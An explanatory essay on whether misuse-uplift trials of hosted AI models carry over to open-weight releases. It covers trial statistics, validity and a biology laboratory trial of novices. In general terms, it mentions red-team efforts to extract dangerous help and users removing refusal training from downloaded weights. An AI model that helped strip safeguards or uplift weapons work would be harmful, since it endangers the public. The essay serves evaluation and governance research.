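# Do misuse uplift findings from hosted AI models apply to open-weight releases?

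## What an uplift study measures, and how people get access to a model

A misuse uplift study measures how much an AI model helps people with tasks that could lead to serious harm, such as producing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Researchers give one group the model, limit a second group to the internet, and compare how well they do. AI companies and governments use the results to help decide whether a model is safe to release and what protection it needs.

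Most of these studies used hosted models, which run on a provider's servers and which people use through an app or a programming interface (API). ChatGPT and Claude are hosted models. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, the DeepSeek models or Moonshot's Kimi, publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the weights, run the model privately and alter it. Citing a trial of a hosted model as evidence about an open-weight release assumes that the result also holds for open-weight models. Whether it does depends on what the trial measured and on what users can do with each kind of access.

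### A difference between two groups

Uplift is the difference in success at a task between people who have a model and people who don't. Its size depends on the users, the task and the comparison as well as the model. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe the usual design in *Long-Form Tasks*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025). Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time, sometimes weeks. The group without the model is the control arm, and its results show how well people do with only search engines, effort and prior schooling. In a randomised trial, participants are assigned to the groups at random, so talent and motivation even out on average and the model is the only systematic difference between the groups.

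Uplift studies differ in what they allow the control arm to use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run such studies or were running them. Some had restricted the control arm to basic internet search, while others had allowed human experts or alternative software. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, point out that search engines now include AI, so control participants may receive part of what the trial meant to withhold. Where the AI helps them, the measured difference between the arms shrinks.

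Trials commonly compare people by the group they were assigned to, regardless of how much they used the model. Several practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues consulted had seen participants use the AI less than the researchers expected. A small difference between groups can therefore mean either that the model could not help much or that participants did not get all the help it could give.

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting usages. The research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means a change in performance from one model version to the next, with no people involved in the comparison. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* is narrower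 than RAND and limits uplift evaluations to bad actors and harmful real-life tasks.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Amazon researchers Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attack planning. They count an improvement as "material uplift" only if it is statistically significant and amounts to at least a tenth of the scoring range. It must also appear both when people write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to revise a plan they already have. The same data could therefore show uplift under RAND's definition but no material uplift under Amazon's. Uplift can also be zero or negative, since a model can mislead the people who rely on it.

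### Three tests that are not uplift studies

A benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, with no user involved. Pencharz and colleagues argue that a high score on factual questions does not show that a model can guide a person through a complex experiment. They built a more demanding test in which the model writes full instructions for a laboratory procedure and a second model grades them against an expert rubric. On one task, the genetic modification of a petunia, the automatic grader judged 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible. Human experts then checked a small sample of the answers that had passed, from the various models tested, and downgraded more than 70% of them. Even if the instructions were flawless, the test would not show whether a beginner could carry them out.

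A refusal test measures whether a model complies with a harmful request, not whether it could help with one. A model may refuse a question it could answer correctly, or comply and get the answer wrong. In its early evaluations, AISI (2024) separately recorded whether the model complied, whether its answer was correct and whether it completed the task. A high refusal rate suggests that a safeguard is working but does not measure capability, and this distinction matters a great deal once users can alter the model.

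In a red-team exercise, testers act as adversaries and try to get dangerous help from a model. Gupta and colleagues value this for finding failures and for proving that a dangerous capability exists. Without a control arm, though, nobody knows how far the same testers would have got without the model. RAND's 2024 red-team study of biological attack planning randomly assigned teams to work with or without a language model, so it is an uplift study despite its name. Impressive output may provide little uplift. In Amazon's own trial, experts rated enough of the model's instruction expert-level to pass the preset threshold in all four weapons domains, but the trial confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain.

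### Reading the numbers

Take an invented trial. Forty novices attempt a laboratory task, 20 with a model and 20 with the internet only. Six succeed with the model and three without it, which gives success rates of 30% and 15%. The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second:

(6/20) ÷ (3/20) = 2.0

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Here the model appears to double people's chances, but nine successes are very few to go on, and a confidence interval expresses how few. The standard method works on the logarithm of the ratio:

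ln 2.0 ± 1.96 × √(1/6 − 1/20 + 1/3 − 1/20) = 0.69 ± 1.24

Converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 6.9. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. These results are therefore compatible with a model that cuts the success rate by about 40% and with one that multiplies it nearly sevenfold. With 200 people in each group and the same two success rates, the interval would narrow to roughly 1.4 to 3.0 and would exclude a ratio of 1, meaning no difference.

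Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose the model raises the success rate from 15% to 30%. By the usual approximation, a trial with 20 people in each group would reach statistical significance only about one time in five. Reaching the customary target of 80% power would take about 120 people in each group. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total. A trial of that size, split evenly, would detect this doubling slightly less than half the time.

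Researchers disagree about whether uplift studies should use formal hypothesis testing. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot with ten participants, argues that it "does not make sense for uplift studies", because nobody is using them for a single go/no-go decision and a rich description of how people work with the model is more useful. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for a stricter significance threshold than usual for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of 0.05. The case for description is good when the aim is to learn how AI changes people's behaviour, but much weaker when the question is whether to release a model's weights. That is about as close to a go/no-go decision as this field comes, and McCaslin and colleagues note that such a release is often irreversible.

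### Laboratory trials, computer-based trials and the weight of biology

In a computer-based trial, people answer questions, analyse data or write a plan. In a laboratory trial, they handle equipment and materials to carry out an experiment, which may succeed or fail. Computer-based trials are cheaper and give participants more freedom to choose their method, but many of the practitioners behind McCaslin and colleagues' guidance considered written plans a highly dubious proxy for a real threat. One reason, according to Pencharz and colleagues, is that written tasks involve no trial and error, and the ability to work out why an experiment failed is probably a major bottleneck. Laboratory trials are artificial too, because participants may make a harmless substitute for safety, and this may not reproduce every difficulty of making the dangerous original.

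The two kinds of trial can give very different impressions. Gupta and colleagues summarise the result of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a computer-based study, as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for novices. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* (2026) describes a laboratory trial in which novices with models had no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure. These findings are compatible because accuracy on written questions and finished laboratory work are different outcomes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, advises against comparing such estimates directly and recommends that future studies separately measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure.

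Both examples are biological, as is most of the evidence on misuse. Of the 11 human studies of CBRN uplift that Gupta and colleagues list, including their own, nine deal wholly or mainly with biology. This is partly because security and law-enforcement agencies have long studied chemical and biological misuse. McCaslin and colleagues see more agreement there than in many other fields about which AI capabilities should cause alarm, so companies have had fairly definite capabilities to test for. Cybersecurity is catching up. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), which AISI commissioned, is an uplift study of people less skilled than expert attackers.

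### Five ways to reach a model

Participants in a trial always receive a model as part of a larger system. Paskov and colleagues describe the treatment as the model together with its system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), safety filters and tools. Much of this system depends on the access modality, which is the way a user reaches the model. The access modality determines what the user can change and what the provider can see or block.

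Which safeguards a model has depends partly on how people access it. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It works by changing the weights, so its effect is included in a copy of them. It does not erase what the model knows, and *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, calls it a thin behavioural layer over that knowledge. A safety classifier is a separate program that screens a hosted model's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous ones. It runs on the provider's servers and is not included when someone downloads the model. A clever prompt may get past both safeguards on a hosted model, but it removes neither, and the provider can fix the weakness afterwards.

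The table sets out the usual position for five forms of access, from least to most user control. Individual providers and contracts differ.

| Form of access | Refusal training intact? | Safety classifiers running? | Use logged? | User able to retrain? | Provider able to withdraw or tighten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Yes | Usually | Yes | No | Yes |
| API | Yes | Usually | Usually | No | Yes |
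| Hosted fine-tuning | At first; further training can weaken it | Usually | Usually | Within the provider's limits | Yes |
| Research access with safeguards reduced | Often not | Often not | Usually | Rarely | Yes |
| Downloaded weights | Only until the user removes it | Only if the user adds them | Not by the developer | Yes | No |

The API row looks like the consumer app row, but a developer who uses an API can write the system prompt and connect the model to other software. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies data and the provider trains a private version of the model on it. The weights never leave the provider's servers, so the provider can reject the data, monitor the result or shut the service down. Research access is for evaluators, who sometimes receive a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse, so they can measure capability without safeguards.

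The factor in the last column can affect even a trial in progress. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher whose team was preparing a cybersecurity study when it began to see "a lot more refusals from the same exact model". The provider had updated the model, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The ability to update a hosted model can disrupt trials, but it is useful for public safety. A developer who has published weights can stop distributing them and release a safer successor, but cannot change the copies that people already hold.

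The row for downloaded weights describes people who run the model themselves. Cloud companies also host open-weight models, and their customers may face logs, filters and account bans, much as they would with any other API. But those customers can avoid these controls by downloading the weights.

Research access with reduced safeguards comes closest to downloaded weights in the first two columns of the table. A trial on a helpful-only model can show what people achieve when the model does not refuse their requests. But participants still use the model as the provider built it, on the provider's servers, and usually cannot train it further.

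## The argument from a hosted-model trial to an open-weight release

Suppose a trial of a hosted model finds little uplift, and a developer cites the result in favour of publishing the weights of a different model. Written out in full, the developer's argument runs as follows:

1. The trial measured the hosted model's effect on its participants well enough.
2. The participants met the same restrictions that users of the open-weight model will meet.
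3. The open-weight model, after any alteration by its users, is no more capable than the hosted model.
4. The participants and the users have equivalent tools.
5. The participants are comparable to the people who might misuse the open-weight model.
6. The baseline is the same, meaning that people without the model can turn to the same resources in both cases.
7. Therefore, the uplift that the trial measured applies to the release.

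The conclusion does not quite follow. The premise about capability is only that the open-weight model is "no more capable" than the hosted one, so the six premises can at best establish that the release gives people no more than the measured uplift. To conclude that the uplift is the same, the developer would have to show that the two models are equally capable. The weaker conclusion is enough for someone who cites a low figure in favour of release, but not for someone who cites a high figure against it, since the open-weight model may be much less capable than the one in the trial.

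### Which kind of validity each premise needs

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, point out that most experiments are highly local. Researchers test one version of a treatment, often in one place, on whichever participants they can get, while their readers want to draw wider conclusions. Paskov and colleagues use the book's vocabulary for AI trials, as does *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. The book defines validity as the approximate truth of an inference. Validity is therefore a property of inferences rather than trials, and the same randomised experiment can support one conclusion well and another badly. Shadish and colleagues distinguish four kinds of validity.

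Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the treatment and the outcome are correlated, and how strongly. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the difference, which becomes doubtful if, say, people in the control arm secretly use a chatbot. The premise that the trial measured its effect well enough requires both. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a 153-participant laboratory trial that was stronger on internal validity than on statistical conclusion validity. Four of the 76 people in the control arm admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them changed no conclusion. But so few people in either arm finished the main sequence of tasks that the trial had little statistical power.

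Construct validity is the extent to which the general terms used to describe a study fit what the study actually tested. In an uplift trial, it depends on what the two arms represent. If the hosted model refused many requests, the trial measured the combined effect of the model and its refusals, so it is wrong to call the result "the uplift from the model". The control arm has to represent what people could use if the developer kept the weights private. A group with search engines and no AI represents that badly once other capable models are free to download. The premises about restrictions and the baseline therefore belong under construct validity.

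External validity concerns whether a causal relationship holds when the people, settings, treatments or outcome measures change. An altered model or a new set of tools is a change in treatment, and a different group of users is a change in people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists "treatment specification mismatch" as a threat to external validity, in which the system studied differs from the system in use in its model family, version, configuration or access modality. Applying findings from a hosted model to another developer's open-weight model can involve all four differences.

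How a premise is classified depends partly on how researchers word their result. If they correctly describe it as the effect of a restricted service, the premise about restrictions becomes a question of external validity rather than construct validity. For a decision, the direction of the error when a premise is false matters more than its classification.

| Premise | Kind of validity | If it is false, the trial's figure is |
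|---|---|---|
| The trial measured its effect well enough | Statistical conclusion and internal | Too high or too low |
| Same restrictions | Construct | Too low, if only the participants met refusals |
| Open-weight model no more capable | External | Too low |
| Equivalent tools | External | Too low if the open model's users have better tools, too high if they have worse |
| Comparable people | External | Too high or too low |
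| Same baseline | Construct | Too high if people already have other capable models, too low if the control arm had help that real users would lack |

Shadish and colleagues usually count a result as general if the effect keeps its sign, even when its size varies. They make an exception where small differences in size have large consequences, as when the outcome is death. Misuse is surely another such case, because nobody would treat the release of a model that raises success from 5% to 6% like the release of one that raises it from 5% to 50%, though both provide uplift.

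Effect sizes can change even when the treatment barely changes. Bit by Bit's *4.4.1 Validity*, part of a textbook on social research, describes 111 experiments, involving about 8.5 million American households, that tested reports comparing a household's electricity use with its neighbours'. The reports consistently lowered consumption, but by less in the later experiments. According to the researcher who analysed them, this was probably because utilities with environmentally minded customers had joined first. A change of participants was apparently enough to shrink the effect, and detecting this took more than a hundred trials, far more than misuse research has.

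An open-weight release may also change several things at once. Scientists can usually defend an extrapolation because it is incremental. Shadish and colleagues give the example of an anti-smoking programme that moves from private to public workplaces, while the treatment, the measurements and the smokers stay much the same. They write that cases in which every feature of a study changes are so rare that they "cannot even construct a plausible example". An open-weight release comes fairly close to such a case, because the model, its safeguards, the tools, the users and the alternatives can all differ from those in the trial, and perhaps only the task stays the same.

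*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for reporting results that makes such gaps visible. Researchers fill in the population and task, the form of AI access, the effect with its interval, the comparison and the period, and add that any wider claim needs more evidence. For the trial by Hong and colleagues, the sentence might read: among novices, mostly undergraduates, access to mid-2025 frontier models without safety classifiers changed completion of the core laboratory sequence from 6.6% to 5.2% (risk ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with internet access without AI, over eight weeks. To apply that result to an open-weight release, a developer has to justify changing nearly every item in the sentence. The template is part of a new set of 33 guidelines, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies.

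### What practitioners say strains these assumptions

Paskov and colleagues interviewed their 16 practitioners in July and August 2025, sorted the answers into nine challenges, and noted which kinds of validity each challenge threatens. The interviews covered uplift studies in general, in fields from biology to law, but most of the complaints are relevant to at least one of the six premises.

The practitioners said they cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ. People's skill with AI also varies and changes over time. The one interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift in a complete novice who had never used generative AI, "just because they don't know how to use the tool", but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. This matters especially for open weights, because people who have them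 can practise for as long as they like.

Another interviewee complained that people conflate two questions: how well people use AI for a task today, and how well they would do if a company launched the model and users then became much better at working with AI over the next few years. The interviewee said the second question is usually the one that matters for safety. A decision to publish weights depends on that second question, whereas a trial directly measures only how well people use AI today.

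A realistic baseline also changes as open models improve and AI spreads through everyday software, so researchers can't keep comparing against an old one. But if they keep updating it, they run into what another interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem, where each new model adds only a little to the last and the comparisons miss a large cumulative change in what people can do.

Several complaints concern the measurement. Control participants may cheat by using AI, which is a greater worry than in a drug trial, where the control group probably could not obtain the drug. Participants also know whether they have AI, so their expectations may affect how they perform. When a provider updates the model mid-study, the comparison between the arms can remain fair if all participants get the update at once, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing system rather than of any one model.

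These reports come from a small and fairly uniform group. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 people they approached, and 14 of the 16 worked at American institutions. They left statistical conclusion validity out of their scheme because the practitioners complained about defining, identifying and generalising effects, not estimating them. Many of the trials were small, so this omission is not evidence that the trials' statistics are sound. The interviews show which assumptions experienced researchers distrust, but not how far a false assumption can shift a result.

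### An invented example in which the error runs either way

Say that 5% of people succeed at some task with the internet alone, and 15% succeed with a hosted model that never refuses. The risk ratio is 3. Now run the trial on the ordinary version of the same model, with its refusals on. Suppose that only a fifth of the participants get real help, and that the rest do exactly as well as they would have done without the model:

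(0.2 × 15%) + (0.8 × 5%) = 7%

The risk ratio in the trial is 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4, a gain of two percentage points. If the developer publishes the model's weights and users remove its refusals, the true ratio is 3, a gain of ten percentage points.

The trial's ratio of 1.4 correctly measures the effect of access to the hosted service, and the error lies in applying it to open weights. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends supplementing the usual comparison by assigned group with a separate estimate of the effect on those who actually received and used the AI. If researchers know who got real help, they can try something similar here. Dividing the two-point gain by the fifth of participants who got help gives the full ten points. This works only if the refused participants lost nothing, not even time, and if those who got help were typical of the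 rest. People who manage to persuade a model to help may well be more skilled than people who give up.

Refusals also make the effect much harder to detect. By the usual approximation, a trial needs about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15%, but about 2,200 for a rise from 5% to 7%. A trial of ordinary size with refusals on would therefore probably find no significant difference, even though the unrestricted model triples people's chances.

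A hosted-model trial can also overstate the uplift from an open-weight release. Suppose the developer publishes a weaker model, and 9% of people succeed with it once it no longer refuses. Its true risk ratio is 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8, lower than the ratio of 3 from an unrestricted trial of the stronger hosted model.

| What people have | Success rate | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 5% | 1.0 |
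| Stronger hosted model, refusals on | 7% | 1.4 |
| Weaker open-weight model, no refusals | 9% | 1.8 |
| Stronger hosted model, no refusals | 15% | 3.0 |

In practice, the hosted model may both be stronger than the open model and refuse requests. With the numbers above, the trial measures a ratio of 1.4, which understates the weaker open model's 1.8. If two fifths of the participants had got help, the trial would have measured 9%, matching the open model's result by coincidence. If three fifths had got help, it would have measured 11%, a ratio of 2.2, which overstates the open model's. So a reader who knows only that the hosted model was stronger and that its refusals were on cannot tell whether the trial overstates or understates the open model's uplift.

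### The ceiling argument

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by settling for an upper bound on uplift instead of an estimate. Researchers test a model that is stronger than the open-weight one, with no safeguards on, and the weaker model should give no more uplift than the stronger one. In the example, the unrestricted trial sets a ceiling of 3, and the open model's 1.8 lies below it. This argument assumes only that people do at least as well with a better model as with a worse one, so the two models need not be alike.

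There is good reason to find the ceiling argument persuasive, because it is a kind of interpolation. Shadish and colleagues count interpolation and extrapolation among the ways scientists generalise, and consider extrapolation much harder. With no model, 5% succeed, and with the stronger model, 15% do, so the success rate with a weaker model should fall somewhere in between.

However, only a low ceiling is reassuring. A ceiling of 3 is compatible with an open model that gives no uplift and with one that nearly triples people's chances. Sampling error raises the ceiling further, because the bound is the top of the confidence interval rather than the observed ratio. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the bound is 2.62, while the observed ratio is 0.79.

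The argument fails if the open-weight model is not weaker at the task in question. General rankings average over many abilities, so a model that trails overall may lead in one field, especially after capability fine-tuning in that field. The argument also covers fewer releases as open models improve, because the models that Hong and colleagues tested in the summer of 2025 can set an upper bound on uplift only for open models that are still weaker than those were.

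The argument also fails if some safeguards stayed on during the trial. In the example, the trial with refusals gave a ratio of 1.4, which is not an upper bound because the model's true ratio is 1.8. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, but turning classifiers off does not by itself undo refusal training.

The argument can also fail, less obviously, when participants leave much of the stronger model's ability unused. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models working alone often scored higher than the novices who had their help. The novices' results therefore measure what those novices got out of the models rather than what the models could do. A weaker model may deliver more than that to a practised user, or inside software that does the prompting and checking for the user. Better models help people at least as much as worse ones only when the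 people and the tools are the same, so the argument still depends on its premises about both.

The risk ratio can exceed the supposed ceiling of 3 in a different group of people, even when the weaker model helps them less in absolute terms. Suppose that in a less educated group, 2% succeed with the internet alone and 8% with the weaker open model. Their success rate is well below the trial's 15%, and their gain of six percentage points is below the trial's ten, but their risk ratio is 4. Anyone who uses the argument has to say which measure the trial bounds, because a bound on the success rate or on the gain in percentage points does not bound the ratio.

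Finally, the ceiling covers only the task that the researchers chose. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed stressed that misuse studies have to narrow the possible routes to harm to be feasible, and that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. The weaker model may help with a step that the trial left out, even if the stronger model did not help with the step that was tested.

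## How much a null result rules out

Only a trial can put an upper limit on uplift. The largest trial that might do so for laboratory biology is by Hong and colleagues, run by the research nonprofit Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Novices with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices without them. This result makes very large effects unlikely, but it doesn't show that AI gives novices no uplift, because the models could still have doubled their chances of completing the tasks.

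### Eight weeks at the bench

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models, then had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: pipetting accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA.

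Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Staff scored the samples without knowing which arm had produced them. The researchers kept the tasks largely separate for safety and simplified some of them, so the trial measured success at a set of skills rather than at making a virus from start to finish.

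### Planned results and later ones

Before participants began, Active Site publicly registered its main outcome as completing all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production). Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is wide because there were only nine successes. If two more people with models had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

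Active Site had also planned to compare the arms on individual tasks.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

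None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, with a P value of 0.059. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would appear about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap widens to 80% against 63%, and the P value falls to 0.025. This evidence is weaker than the P value suggests, because people decide for themselves whether to keep attending, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are comparable. The researchers also tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and dividing the usual 0.05 threshold equally among them would leave 0.0125 for each. A planned exploratory analysis found that the model arm succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

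Active Site departed from its plan by switching to a significance test better suited to small numbers and lowering the pass mark for virus production. It made both changes before the analysts knew who was in which arm, so it could not have chosen them to favour one side.

The most widely quoted estimate of a benefit comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. Because so few people completed the tasks, they pooled all five in a Bayesian model, which starts from weak assumptions about plausible effects and updates them with the data. They estimated that access to AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The interval for the main outcome also ends at 2.62, but this is a coincidence, since that outcome is completing three tasks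 rather than succeeding at a typical one.

Pooling gives a more precise estimate by assuming that the effects on different tasks are related. The assumption is reasonable, and alternative versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates. But the researchers chose this approach after the trial proved less informative than they had hoped, so the pooled estimate deserves less weight than a planned result of the same size.

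They also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. For every step but the final completion of cloning, 21 of the 22, more people reached it in the model arm than in the other arm. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's own summary, gives the count as 16 of 17. Both counts are much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses would be, because the steps are not independent. A group that gets ahead early, through help or luck, will tend to stay ahead. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The halfway milestones that Active Site had registered in advance give weaker evidence in the same direction. The model arm did better on three of the four and about equally well on virus production, but none of the differences was significant.

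*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the laboratory evidence as mixed, which seems fair. People with access to AI models probably got somewhat further than those without, but the trial did not establish whether more of them could finish.

### A trial designed to find a much larger effect

Active Site chose its sample size on the assumption that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the model arm would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each arm, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference in a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. The assumed control-arm success rate for cell culture was close to the actual rate (53% assumed, 55% actual), but the assumed rates were far too high for cloning (58.5% assumed, 18% actual) and virus production (42% assumed, 12% actual).

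Given the control arm's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Odds are successes divided by failures, so they differ from success rates. Five people in the control arm succeeded and 71 failed, which gives odds of 0.070. Doubling the odds gives 0.141 and tripling them gives 0.211. To turn odds back into a success rate, divide them by one plus themselves:

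0.141 ÷ 1.141 = 12.3%

0.211 ÷ 1.211 = 17.4%

If the models had nearly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 12.3%, the trial's one-sided test would have missed the effect almost two times in three. It would have missed a rise to 17.4% about one time in four. By the usual approximation, a two-sided test would have missed the smaller rise about 77% of the time and the larger one about 45% of the time.

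The same approximation gives the sample needed to detect an exact doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 320 people per arm

That is 640 people in total, about four times as many as took part. The number is this high mainly because the base rate was low. If 18.8% of the control arm had succeeded, as planned, just under 90 people per arm would have been enough to detect a doubling.

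A developer who wants to cite a null result in favour of releasing weights needs evidence that the effect is small, which is harder still to get. A small trial can easily miss a real effect. Even if the models truly made no difference, the trial would have needed about 460 people per arm for an 80% chance that its 95% interval would exclude a doubling.

How much uplift the trial rules out depends partly on whether uplift is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In percentage points, the interval for the main outcome runs from a loss of 9.9 to a gain of 6.9, which excludes the 21.6-point gain that Active Site designed the trial to detect. Doubling the 6.6% success rate observed without AI would be a gain of 6.6 points, just inside the interval. As a ratio, the interval includes effects of up to 2.62-fold, because the true success rate without AI may be lower than 6.6%. Anyone who says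 the trial rules out large uplift should therefore specify whether "large" refers to percentage points or multiples.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the outcome before they learned it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

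| Median forecast for the core tasks | Internet only | With models | Gain in points | Ratio of medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The superforecasters' predictions were closest to the actual success rates and the virologists' were furthest away, although the groups are small and the differences between them are noisy. The virologists greatly overestimated how well novices would do in general, but the ratio implied by their two medians, 1.3, is the lowest forecast ratio in the table and almost identical to the 1.32 that the pooled analysis later estimated for the core sequence.

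The forecasters were therefore surprised partly by how hard the tasks are for beginners, with or without AI. The trial's interval excludes the 15-point gain implied by the overall medians but not the ratio of 2.3, so people who had expected AI to roughly double a novice's chances were not clearly wrong.

The results had a modest effect on the forecasters' estimates of danger. Before the trial, their median estimate was a 0.3% chance that in 2028 humans would cause a disease outbreak, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. After they learned the results, the median fell to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

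Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a repeat of the trial with newer models would change their estimates of outbreak risk. If it found 25% success with models and 5% without, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%. They expected a lower success rate in the model arm, with a median prediction of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These figures are opinions, not measurements of risk, but they suggest that informed people would treat a positive trial as important evidence. The forecasters revised their estimates only slightly after the null result, which was about the right response.

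### When the model gives the wrong advice

A null result carries over to other models much better if its cause has little to do with the model. If novices failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily get from text, a better model might not help them much. But if they failed because the models misled them, the finding may no longer hold once the models improve.

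In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND used the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts to look for the cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the cloning task, which begins with a step that people can do entirely on a computer, choosing the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them. In the trial's original records, 56 of the 60 people in the model arm who requested materials requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most of the failures appeared to happen at the bench.

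According to the notebooks, many of the 56 ordered the correct pieces of DNA along with others, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and another four used an unsuitable method. That left 29 whose experiment could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is a 41% success rate at the hands-on stage, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written prompts better. Hong and colleagues had noticed that models frequently proposed incorrect sequences and materials for cloning, but the reanalysis suggests that these errors mattered more than Hong and colleagues' counts implied.

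If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to choose correctly, and they had then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the model arm would have completed the cloning task. That is 32%, against 18% in the control arm. By this rough calculation, the risk ratio for that task would have been nearly 1.8 instead of 0.85.

This is probably too optimistic. The 29 who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the rest, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed at the bench anyway. Cloning is only one of the three core tasks. Testing advice doesn't show how people would perform with it, so novices with accurate instructions might still run into the next obstacle. The reanalysis does undermine the use of this trial as proof that the need for manual skill stops novices.

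Jia, Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues also doubt that barrier, arguing in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers them some support, because more than half the novices without AI learned cell culture, which depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. However, participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that practical demonstration still mattered and that chatbots were not the best source of it.

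### Why comparing forms of access takes so many people

The trial compared people who had access to models with people who did not. Whether its finding applies to open weights depends on how much the uplift from downloaded weights differs from the uplift from hosted access. Measuring that difference takes far more people than measuring either uplift alone.

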